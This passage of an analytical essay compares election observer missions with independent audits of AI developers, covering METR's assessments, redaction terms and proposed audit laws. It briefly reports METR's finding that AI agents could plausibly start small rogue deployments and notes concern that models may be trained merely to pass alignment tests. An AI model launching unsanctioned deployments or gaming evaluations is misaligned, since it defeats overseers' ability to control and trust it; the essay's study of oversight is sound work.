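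These rules protect the public from the host but not from the mission's own haste.

### Praise for Kenya before the results were settled

Kenyans voted on 8 August 2017. President Uhuru Kenyatta was seeking a second term against Raila Odinga. Officials at each of about 40,000 polling stations recorded the result on a paper form and were supposed to send the figures and a picture of the form to the electoral commission. Figures soon appeared on a public website, but many of the forms did not, so outsiders could see the totals but not check them.

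Missions from the EU, the African Union, the Commonwealth and The Carter Center presented their preliminary findings on 10 August and commended the voting. The EU's chief observer reported no signs of manipulation, and John Kerry, who co-led The Carter Center's mission, said he was confident that the commission's process would let people prove the integrity of each vote. The next day, the commission declared that Kenyatta had won by 54.3 per cent to 44.7.

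On 1 September, Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the result by four votes to two and ordered a new election. The majority found that the commission had broken the constitution and the law, particularly in how it transmitted and verified the results. The commission had declared a winner before all the polling-station forms were available, and some of the forms the court examined lacked security features. It also failed to give the full access to its servers that the court had ordered, and the majority held this against it.

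The missions had a reasonable defence. Their written statements noted that officials were still tallying the results, and most of their praise was for what happened inside polling stations, where the court found much less to criticise. The judges did not find that Odinga had won. A quick count by the Elections Observation Group, a coalition of Kenyan citizen organisations, had put Kenyatta at about 54 per cent, very close to the official figure. The missions also had to consider that more than 1,000 people had died in violence after the disputed 2007 election.

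However, few Kenyans were likely to read the written caveats. They heard well-known foreigners praise the election while the opposition was alleging that the results had been tampered with. Odinga accused the observers of helping to cover up fraud. Even if Kenyatta had more votes, the missions had lent their reputation to a process whose most disputed part they had been unable to check.

A better statement would have begun by saying that the missions could not yet judge the results because the commission had not published all the forms. The missions could then have praised the polling staff without seeming to endorse the announcement that followed. They could also have said when they would report again, giving the commission a reason to publish the missing forms by then.

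### Did the OAS raise a false alarm in Bolivia?

In Bolivia's presidential election on 20 October 2019, Evo Morales needed either a majority, or at least 40 per cent of the vote and a ten-point lead, to avoid a runoff against Carlos Mesa. The electoral authority published an unofficial preliminary count on election night, but stopped updating it with about 84 per cent of the tally sheets processed and Morales 7.9 points ahead. When updates resumed almost a day later, with about 95 per cent processed, his lead was just over ten points.

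That evening, the OAS mission expressed concern at a "drastic and hard-to-explain" change in the trend. Protests spread. The official count eventually put Morales 10.57 points ahead, and his government agreed to an audit by the OAS. On 10 November, the auditors announced that they could not validate the result and thought a ten-point lead for Morales was statistically unlikely. He offered a new election but resigned later that day, after the head of the armed forces urged him to. More than 30 people died in the unrest that autumn.

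If the sheets were of equal size and the two counts agreed, Morales must have led by about 25 points in the last 16 per cent of sheets for his lead to grow from 7.9 points to 10.57. That looks suspicious if the late sheets came from the same sorts of places as the early ones, but it might be ordinary if they came mainly from villages where he was popular.

Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez tested the second explanation in *Do Shifts in Late-Counted Votes Signal Fraud?* (2022). They found that differences between regions and between rural and urban areas explained most of the trend towards Morales. The OAS had also relied on an apparent jump in his share near the end of the count. The researchers concluded that this jump came from errors in method and coding, and that the trend could be explained without assuming fraud.

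The OAS replied that its critics had examined only one part of its audit. Its auditors had also reported forged signatures, burned tally sheets and data passing through servers outside the official system. They identified 226 tally sheets that seemed to show the same handwriting, though several people should have filled them in. Morales had cleared the ten-point threshold by only about 35,000 votes, so a few hundred false sheets could have mattered. The OAS also objected that a statistical analysis of the official figures depends on the accuracy of data that its auditors had reason to doubt.

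Idrobo and his colleagues make the stronger statistical argument. Their work doesn't show that the election was clean, because a count that included forged tally sheets could still show an ordinary-looking trend. But the OAS cannot use its audit to justify what its mission said on 21 October, before the audit had begun. At that point the mission's evidence was the interruption and the shift, and it had not shown that the shift was unusual for the places that had not yet reported.

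The authority had stopped publishing results for nearly a day, when the results so far pointed to a runoff, and had not explained why. That was a strong statement the mission could make without any statistics, and it was right to make it at once. But it should have compared the late tally sheets with earlier ones from similar places before calling the new figures hard to explain.

AI evaluators could make the same mistake with unfinished tests. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 1,000 tasks. The 800 short ones finish on the first day with eight violations, a rate of 1 per cent. The 200 long ones finish later with 12 violations, which brings the overall rate to 2 per cent. The rate has doubled even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The evaluator would understate the risk by publishing the first figure as the agent's violation rate, and would raise a false alarm by reporting the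 increase as a sign that the agent was getting worse.

### What did METR agree to leave out?

METR's work for its *Frontier Risk Report* resembles an election observation mission to several countries at once. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, to find out whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models.

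METR concluded that AI agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected that limit to weaken considerably within months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. But no company could approve or reject the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes after reading their comments. This was progress and brought METR close to the position of an election mission, because some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

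Other terms were much weaker. A company could leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, so it could read METR's private report about itself before deciding whether to stay. METR names four participants, but readers cannot know whether there was ever a fifth. If a company with unusually bad results had left, METR could have described the remaining companies accurately and still given too favourable a picture of the industry. An announcement like the one in paragraph 7 would prevent this, because the public would know which companies had started.

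Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective decision. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. Where there was no note, material could still be missing, but readers could reasonably assume that METR did not consider it important.

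METR was unusually frank in disclosing that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected the pilot's design and some of its decisions during the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

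METR was right to leave out a claim it couldn't defend. Election observers promise to do the same when they agree to rely on verifiable evidence. An evaluator should also leave out flattering claims that are equally weak. If it cuts only the unflattering ones, its report will favour the companies even if every statement in it is true. METR's admission doesn't show that this happened, and METR stands by its conclusions. But because of the admission, readers can allow for the possibility, and few election missions have been as open about their own diplomacy.

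### METR's earlier reviews

A summary of redactions can help readers judge whether the missing material sounds important without revealing it. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked whether the redactions had affected its conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR replied that they hadn't, and listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI.

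In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and METR's public review summarises Anthropic's case and the redactions. METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, and an account of how the reviews differed.

METR did something similar with Anthropic's February report on AI systems that automate research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk anyway. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. Anthropic was expected to revise its report, so METR published both an original and updated review and recommended that readers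 use the original.

It is good practice for an evaluator to publish both the draft a company read and the final version, so that readers can judge each change for themselves. The company may have corrected a mistake, but it may also have persuaded the evaluator to soften a criticism, and readers can't tell which from the final version alone.

The same review shows that a redaction notice may not account for all the unpublished evidence behind a report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the company's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and surveys that it had not published. METR tried to mark where such evidence had influenced its own conclusions. Without those marks, readers could easily have taken "no redactions" to mean that they could check all the evidence.

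### Most of the evidence on Anthropic's research

METR went much further inside a single company when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and made researchers available to explain them. The company could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

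The public evidence for METR's best-known conclusion, that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, is fairly imprecise. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, and found that scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Uncertainty in the models' scores gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

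From these figures alone, a reader could conclude that Anthropic had hardly accelerated or that its pace had almost tripled. METR's team had seen more evidence, and most of its members estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They also estimated, again subjectively, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions that removed most of METR's best evidence also removed its analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might slow research down again. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That may be the most alarming statement in the report, and readers cannot check the analysis behind it. METR wrote that they must rely on its judgement "much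 more than would be ideal".

Idrobo and his colleagues could challenge the OAS because Bolivia's results were public, down to the individual polling station. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence in the same way. If METR's analysts made a coding error as serious as the one in Bolivia, it could go unnoticed for years. Cotra gives another reason for more people to examine such evidence. Companies report how well their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

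The assessment still had value despite the redactions. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public would probably not have learned this if no outsider had read the private version.

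METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact information from this review too, but the criticism still appeared.

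### Could Parliament read the redacted report?

Anthropic refused to give a House of Commons committee the full version of METR's report because it feared helping other developers. In its letter of refusal, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company said it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

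Byrne's distinction is sound, because Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the evidence applies to competitors, and a parliamentary committee is not one. The company could still worry about leaks, or about setting a precedent for legislatures in countries it trusts less. A reading room, where a few members and a technical adviser could study the report without taking a copy, would address the worry about leaks better than the worry about precedent.

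The committee could then publish a short statement on whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. This would give the public a second opinion from people whom Anthropic did not choose, although other researchers still could not examine the evidence. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, wants the United States Congress to go further and subpoena the company. Byrne has so far only made a request, whereas Kenya's Supreme Court could compel access to the electoral commission's servers and draw its own conclusions when the commission did not fully obey.

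### What can each company remove?

The current terms differ in what a company can take out of a report and in what the evaluator can tell readers about it.

| Arrangement | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any non-public information about itself | That a redaction occurred. METR did this only if it considered the material highly relevant. |
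| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Confidential information, and results about unreleased models | What it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

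As written, Anthropic's right to withhold is the broadest. It covers "any non-public information", which could include nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees, because evaluators are embedded to see what isn't public. In October, Anthropic said it was having evaluators "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk. Three weeks later, readers got the conclusions but less than half of the best evidence.

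Under Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding makes it look bad. This will help in obvious cases, but less when the evidence behind an embarrassing finding is also confidential, as it often is. OpenAI could remove that evidence for a legitimate reason and leave a criticism that looks unsupported, so it matters that Apollo can explain how the removal affected the argument. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess.

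A more troubling term bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds no record of this, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it, and OpenAI may then be able to work out who told Apollo.

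Asking for confirmation is sensible. An election observer who hears about a stuffed ballot box should also look for evidence before reporting it as fact. But the observer doesn't need the government to confirm the allegation, and can report that several officials made it independently. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and explain how that limits its own conclusions. If OpenAI declined often, readers would draw an inference from the refusals.

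### A minimum reporting rule for AI audits

The observers' sequence needs some changes for AI audits. An election has a date that everyone knows, but the public may not know that an audit is happening at all. Evaluators also have to accept some redactions, which election observers do not. The following rule would be a reasonable minimum for any audit that ends in a public conclusion:

1. **Notice.** Before the work begins, the evaluator names the developer, the question it wants to answer, its team and the planned dates. If either side ends the audit early, the evaluator announces this within a week and gives the reason, or says that it cannot.
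2. **Scope.** The report lists the models, products and period that the evaluator examined, and the important ones that it did not. Any conclusion in the summary or at a press conference keeps to that scope.
3. **Access refused.** The report lists what the evaluator asked for and did not get, and says which conclusions might have changed as a result.
4. **Redactions.** The text shows where the developer removed something and what kind of information it was. Each main finding carries a label saying whether the published evidence is enough to support it, supports it partly or hardly supports it at all.
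5. **Deadline.** The evaluator publishes its main findings within two weeks of finishing and a full report within two months. The developer sees each text a week beforehand, and the evaluator publishes a list of any changes of substance that it made in response.

The deadline is realistic, since METR published its assessment of Anthropic, with redactions, a week after the work ended. A developer that has not finished its redactions on time could ask for an extension, but the evaluator would announce the delay and the reason. Without that rule, a developer could suppress a report by never finishing its redactions. If an evaluator finds a weakness that attackers could use, it should tell the developer immediately and withhold the technical details until there is a fix, but it can still report on time that the weakness exists.

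The labels in the fourth item would help readers most. METR's table of redacted evidence already gives some of this information, but a label next to each finding would reach people who read only the summary. The doubling of Anthropic's pace would probably be labelled partly supported, because the index suggests it but allows a wide range. The finding on bottlenecks would be labelled hardly supported, though it could still be right.

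Developers will object most to the notice. A company might leave an audit for a mundane reason, such as losing the employee who ran it, and still see headlines about what it had to hide. METR offered silent exits because it feared for its relationships with companies, and some of the four might have refused to take part otherwise. That was probably a reasonable concession for a first attempt with no established template, but METR should not repeat it in its next exercise, tentatively planned for late 2026. Four large companies have now completed the process and seen that they can withstand the result, so METR could ask them to let it announce their participation at the start and their withdrawal if they leave.

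## What happens when the host can choose lenient observers?

Even when observers follow every reporting rule, a government may prefer to quote somebody else. Ten organisations observed Azerbaijan's parliamentary election in February 2020. ODIHR concluded in a 42-page final report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, concluded in 10 pages that the election was competitive, open and free. GUAM, a small regional organisation that includes Azerbaijan, declared that the election had met the OSCE's own standards.

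*Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) defines low-quality observers, often called zombie monitors, as groups neither willing nor able to report fraud, and counts the CIS and GUAM among them. Its middle category includes honest but inexperienced groups and skilled groups that are usually lenient towards their own member states.

### How do they imitate real missions?

A low-quality mission may be a few people who arrive for election day and visit hardly any polling stations. Such missions don't run quick counts, and some have praised an election before voting ended. Most write no final report or keep it private.

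Voters would have trouble spotting the difference. The groups have official-sounding names, recruit well-known former politicians and copy the wording of one another's standards and reports. One of them, the Central European Group for Political Monitoring, has no physical headquarters. Another, CIS-EMO, was founded in Nizhny Novgorod, Russia, as a nongovernmental organisation, but its reports are almost identical to those of the CIS.

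Cambodia's government stopped the main opposition party from competing in the 2018 election, and the EU and the UN refused to observe it. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) reports that the government instead hosted politicians from right-wing populist parties in Europe and presented their praise as the approval of "EU observers". Asked about the missing opposition, a member of the UK Independence Party replied, "The opposition, I know nothing about it".

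Most governments would rather add lenient observers than replace credible ones with them. Refusing ODIHR looks suspicious, but a government that invites both kinds can point to its openness and quote whichever verdict it prefers. In Belarus in 2001, state-controlled media gave more publicity to the CIS's praise than to the OSCE's criticism. Some governments also invite lenient observers as a favour to allies. COMESA, the trade bloc that observed Zambia's election with the African Union, describes hosting its observers as a sign of solidarity among its members.

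### How common are low-quality observers?

Sunn Bush and colleagues identified 141 organisations that observed national elections between 2000 and 2020. Their data cover 1,067 elections, excluding those in long-established rich democracies. Low-quality observers attended about 23 per cent of the elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020. High-quality observers attended about as many elections as before, so by 2020 the two kinds were almost equally common.

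These figures depend on how the researchers measured quality. Their main test was whether an organisation had endorsed the Declaration of Principles, and 107 had not. They also tried a test based on publication, which an organisation failed if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. That test caught 113 organisations, 14 of which had endorsed the Declaration. By comparison, high-quality observers' reports averaged 43 pages. The totals allow a comparison of the two tests:

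| | Passed the publication test | Failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the Declaration | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Did not endorse it | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Total | 28 | 113 | 141 |

A missing endorsement is a good warning sign, because 93 per cent of the organisations without one failed the publication test. But an endorsement is weak reassurance, since about 41 per cent of endorsers failed too, which is not very surprising when nobody vets them.

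Neither test measures whether an organisation's verdicts are accurate. The Southern African Development Community (SADC) counts as low-quality, although it trains its observers and has a code of conduct. Its member governments don't let it release final reports. Even so, the figures it published from Zambia in 2026 were more informative than anything a group with no office is likely to produce. The low-quality category therefore includes some real organisations with limited freedom as well as fake ones.

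Russia is the main sponsor of low-quality observers. In 2018, people connected to its government helped create a group called AFRIC, which later observed elections in Zimbabwe, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the researchers' model, an otherwise average country that exports nothing to Russia has a 42 per cent chance of hosting at least one low-quality group. The chance rises to 60 per cent if the country sends Russia a quarter of its exports.

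Membership of authoritarian regional organisations seems to matter as well. The model predicts a 58 per cent chance for a country whose fellow members are mostly very undemocratic and 37 per cent for one whose fellow members are more democratic. However, under the endorsement test this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also counted the organisations a country shared with Russia, so those organisations may account for much of it.

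A country's own level of democracy predicted whether it hosted low-quality observers less reliably than either of these links did. Botswana, for example, is a democracy but often hosts them. This weakens the common explanation that governments invite such observers only to cover up fraud. However, the links with Russia don't prove that Russian pressure is the cause, because countries that trade heavily with Russia also tend to share a region and a history with it.

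### What do conflicting verdicts do to public opinion?

Morrison and colleagues studied elections for national leaders held from 1990 to 2012 in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies. International observers attended 328 of these elections. The researchers used news reports to find out what each observer group had concluded, since few voters read observers' own websites. They counted protests, riots and other confrontations from the third to the thirtieth day after the vote.

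For an average election with two observer groups, their model predicts about 12 such events if both groups condemn the election and about two if one condemns it and the other approves.

This is a large effect, but it rests on few cases. Clear disagreement occurred in only 9 per cent of elections with several groups, or about 30 at most. The researchers controlled for the quality of the election, earlier unrest and media censorship. When they compared elections within the same country, disagreement was still associated with roughly 80 per cent fewer events. But a government that is good at finding friendly observers may also be good at discouraging protest in ways these controls miss.

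An experiment avoids that problem. In December 2022, the researchers recruited 583 people in Turkey through Facebook advertisements and asked them to imagine a presidential election ten years later. In this scenario, either the governing AK Party or the opposition won by 1 per cent, and the loser alleged fraud. Some people read that observers from the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States had both rejected the election. Others read that one organisation, chosen at random, had approved it and the other had rejected it.

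People who read conflicting verdicts were more likely to believe the election was free and fair, and less inclined to support protests. They also expressed less support for threats and vandalism, but those differences could have been due to chance. Only 14 per cent of the sample supported the AK Party, whose leader had won about 53 per cent of the vote in 2018, so the results mainly describe people outside the governing party.

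The experiment also did not test the choice a government faces. People who read conflicting verdicts saw an approval in place of one of the condemnations the others saw. A government that invites a lenient group beside ODIHR adds an approval without removing ODIHR's criticism, so the experiment may overstate what the government would gain.

Fewer protests can mean fewer deaths, as Morrison and colleagues acknowledge, but they can also mean that a government gets away with fraud. Either way, the host can benefit if people become less sure that the critical observers are right, even if no one believes the lenient ones.

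### Can credible observers shut out the others?

Joint statements reduce the number of competing verdicts, but only among organisations willing to negotiate a shared text, and the CIS has no reason to sign one that includes ODIHR's criticism.

A stricter endorsement list, with an entry test, would exclude most of the fakes, but it would also give existing members power over their rivals. They could reject a new group because it was cheap, unfamiliar or critical of their work, and call this protecting standards. A mostly Western list might not persuade voters either. In a survey experiment in Tunisia, most people considered observers from the Arab League, whose members were all undemocratic, more credible than European ones. Well-known Western organisations also don't always deserve their reputation, given the European Parliament's friendly verdicts on some post-Soviet elections.

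Public criteria would let journalists judge observer groups without a gatekeeper. They could report how many observers a group sent, how long those observers stayed, who paid them and whether the group publishes final reports. They could also check the group's record. Kelley classed groups as less critical if they criticised highly problematic elections less than half the time. Someone must still decide which elections were highly problematic, and a voter watching the news may never see the record. But public criteria are the best of the three remedies because a new group can earn a good record without its competitors' permission.

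AI evaluation is more exposed to the cartel problem than election observation because it has few evaluators, and many of them share funders and friends. If developers or governments admitted only members of the AI Evaluator Forum, for instance, its members would have a financial reason to keep the Forum small.

### What does the White House Accord ask of developers?

Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

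1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

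The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists "police yourselves" as one of the accord's three basic terms. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

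The third layer is the weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Under the accord, Anthropic could count both METR, which takes no money from it, and Accenture, which it pays, as independent evaluators.

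The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards for AI safety. They know the technology well, but they would be helping to write the rules for their own examination. The governments of the CIS similarly adopted their own framework for observing one another's elections in 2002.

### Who may audit, and who chooses the auditor?

Illinois has the most detailed rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the state's law as the first in the United States to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. California and New York already required these developers to publish safety frameworks.

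Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit duty begins in 2028 for frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the developer's safety documents. It also names everyone who worked on the audit and discloses any conflicts of interest.

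The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. These are good rules, but the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit mostly checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

The ban on financial interests may be hard to apply. An auditor that owned shares in Anthropic would clearly break it. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses use Claude, and a court might have to decide whether that counts as a financial interest in Anthropic.

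California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 requires them to register with the state (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)) before they offer or carry out an audit (Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*). SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supported both bills, also reports that Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

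The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. Its representative warned that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. That could happen if the register opens before the working groups finish, because auditors would advertise their registration as a mark of quality, much as weak observer groups can advertise their endorsement of the Declaration.

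The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft, includes provisions on independent verification. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that it would greatly expand the Illinois approach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also addresses whether federal law should override state AI laws. The draft could therefore affect whether the Illinois rules ever apply.

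The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The second exception is risky because the developer runs the search and could judge its critics unsuitable.

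| | Who may audit? | Who selects the auditor? | Who licenses auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | In practice, the developer | Nobody |
| Illinois | A competent third party with no financial interest | The developer | The audit clause requires no licence |
| California | Registered auditors, with standards to follow | Whoever commissions the audit | The state keeps a register |
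| Virginia | Undecided | Undecided | Possibly a state agency |
| EU code of practice | Qualified independent external evaluators | The developer | Nobody |

### Would licensing keep out lenient auditors?

Licensing would keep out auditors with no relevant staff or experience, but it would do less about competent auditors who are unwilling to criticise a client. SADC, with its trained observers and code of conduct, might well pass a licensing test and still be unable to publish its final reports.

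The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's fraudulent accounts, as evidence that auditors risk their reputation when they approve a company's figures. But neither that risk nor their professional licences stopped Andersen's accountants from approving Enron's accounts.

AI auditing also has no settled methods on which a licensing body could test auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A detailed exam would favour whichever methods the first licensed auditors used, and an expensive one would favour large firms. A licence should therefore require only relevant expertise, good security and full disclosure of conflicts of interest, and the state should be able to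 withdraw it for misconduct.

Researchers should be able to test public models without a commission. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 defined an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. That definition would exclude many of these researchers, leaving them free to work.

### What if somebody else assigned the auditor?

Suppose ten licensed auditors are available to examine a developer with a serious safety problem. Two are lenient and would never report it. The other eight would each find and report it 80 per cent of the time. If the developer picks the auditor and knows who is lenient, it can be certain of a clean report. If an outside body draws the auditor at random, the chance of a clean report falls to 36 per cent. If the problem persists and the body draws again from all ten the next year, the chance of two clean reports in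 a row is 13 per cent.

Assigning auditors to developers also removes the auditors' fear that a critical report will lose them the next contract. No election body can impose observers on an unwilling government, but a state could legally require developers to accept the auditors they are assigned. The assigning body would need to match auditors to the work, since an expert in biological weapons may know little about how AI agents subvert monitoring. Developers could object to an auditor with ties to a competitor or poor security, provided they published their reasons. Two-year terms would give auditors time to learn how a company works.

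Developers could lobby the body that assigns auditors, just as they could lobby one that distributed a levy. The government could instead do the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry to examine roughly five frontier developers. That may be true, but a single government auditor would have nobody to correct its mistakes. It seems safer to assign private auditors and have a government institute that can repeat some of their work.

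### Can auditors check one another?

Desai wants auditors to face independent quality review. The reviewer needs to repeat part of the work as well as read the finished report, because a lenient auditor can write a careful account of a weak investigation.

Suppose an auditor examines 3,000 sessions and reports no violations, but has overlooked 24. A reviewer who re-examines a random 300 of those sessions, and recognises violations reliably, has a more than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. One missed violation could be an honest mistake, so the reviewer would examine more sessions before accusing the auditor of leniency. This method works less well for judgements about a company's culture or its monitoring, which can't be rechecked by counting.

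Peer reviewers also have their own interests. Friends of the auditor may be too kind, and competitors may exaggerate faults to win the next assignment. Whoever assigns the auditors should therefore choose the reviewers too, and the auditor should be able to publish a reply. Each review gives more people access to confidential material, so it makes sense to review a random sample of audits instead of all of them.

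### Should developers publish every audit they commission?

A developer can get a misleading result even from honest auditors if it commissions several reports and publishes only the most favourable. In the example above, each honest auditor misses the problem 20 per cent of the time. If the developer commissions five separate audits and the auditors' mistakes are unrelated, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one report will be clean. If the developer had to publish all five, readers would also see any critical reports.

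The Illinois publication rule only partly achieves this. Its 30-day deadline starts running when the developer receives the annual report, so a developer that dismissed an auditor before then might have nothing to publish. Extra voluntary audits could also stay private. A law requiring every audit's opening notice and outcome to be entered in a public register could fix both problems. Narrow technical tests would need an exemption, or developers might stop asking outsiders to look for weaknesses. A test should lose its exemption once the developer publicly cites it as evidence of safety.

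Publishing every audit would not protect the public from an auditor chosen for leniency, and it would produce more conflicting verdicts. People in the Turkish experiment who knew about both verdicts had a better opinion of the election than those who read only criticism. A developer might likewise benefit from placing a friendly audit beside a critical one. The register should therefore show who chose and paid each auditor. When two audits of the same system disagree, the auditors should publish a short joint note explaining whether they examined different evidence or drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

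## Do observers' findings have consequences?

Governments that look for lenient observers must expect to gain something from a good verdict. But an observer mission cannot annul an election, fine anybody or order a recount. Any consequences of its findings come from others, such as voters, judges, donors and foreign governments. AI evaluators also depend on others to act on their findings, because they cannot stop a developer from releasing a model.

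### Why would a cheating government invite observers?

In October 1958, the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the OAS and the UN to send observers, and both refused. Iran invited no observers to its 2009 election, and US President Barack Obama cited their absence when he questioned the result. By 2006, observers were attending more than 80 per cent of the world's elections.

*The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011) attributes this change to signalling. Powerful democracies increasingly favoured governments they believed to be democratic, particularly after the Cold War, but could not easily tell which were sincere. Honest governments without an established reputation invited observers as a sign that they had nothing to hide. As more did so, foreign governments began to treat a refusal as evidence of cheating. Governments that cheated therefore invited observers too, hoping to fool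 them.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose donors give 100 units of aid to a government they think is honest, none to one they think cheats, and 40 if they are unsure. For the government, inviting observers is as bad as losing 10 units of aid, mostly because it gives up some control. An honest government always gets a good verdict, while a cheat has a 30 per cent chance of one.

At first, a government that doesn't invite observers gets 40. An honest government gets 90 if it invites them, so it does. A cheating government would get only 20 on average, so it doesn't. But once every honest government invites observers, donors can infer that any government that doesn't is cheating, and they give it nothing. The cheating government then invites observers too, because 20 is better than nothing.

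The argument needs three conditions:

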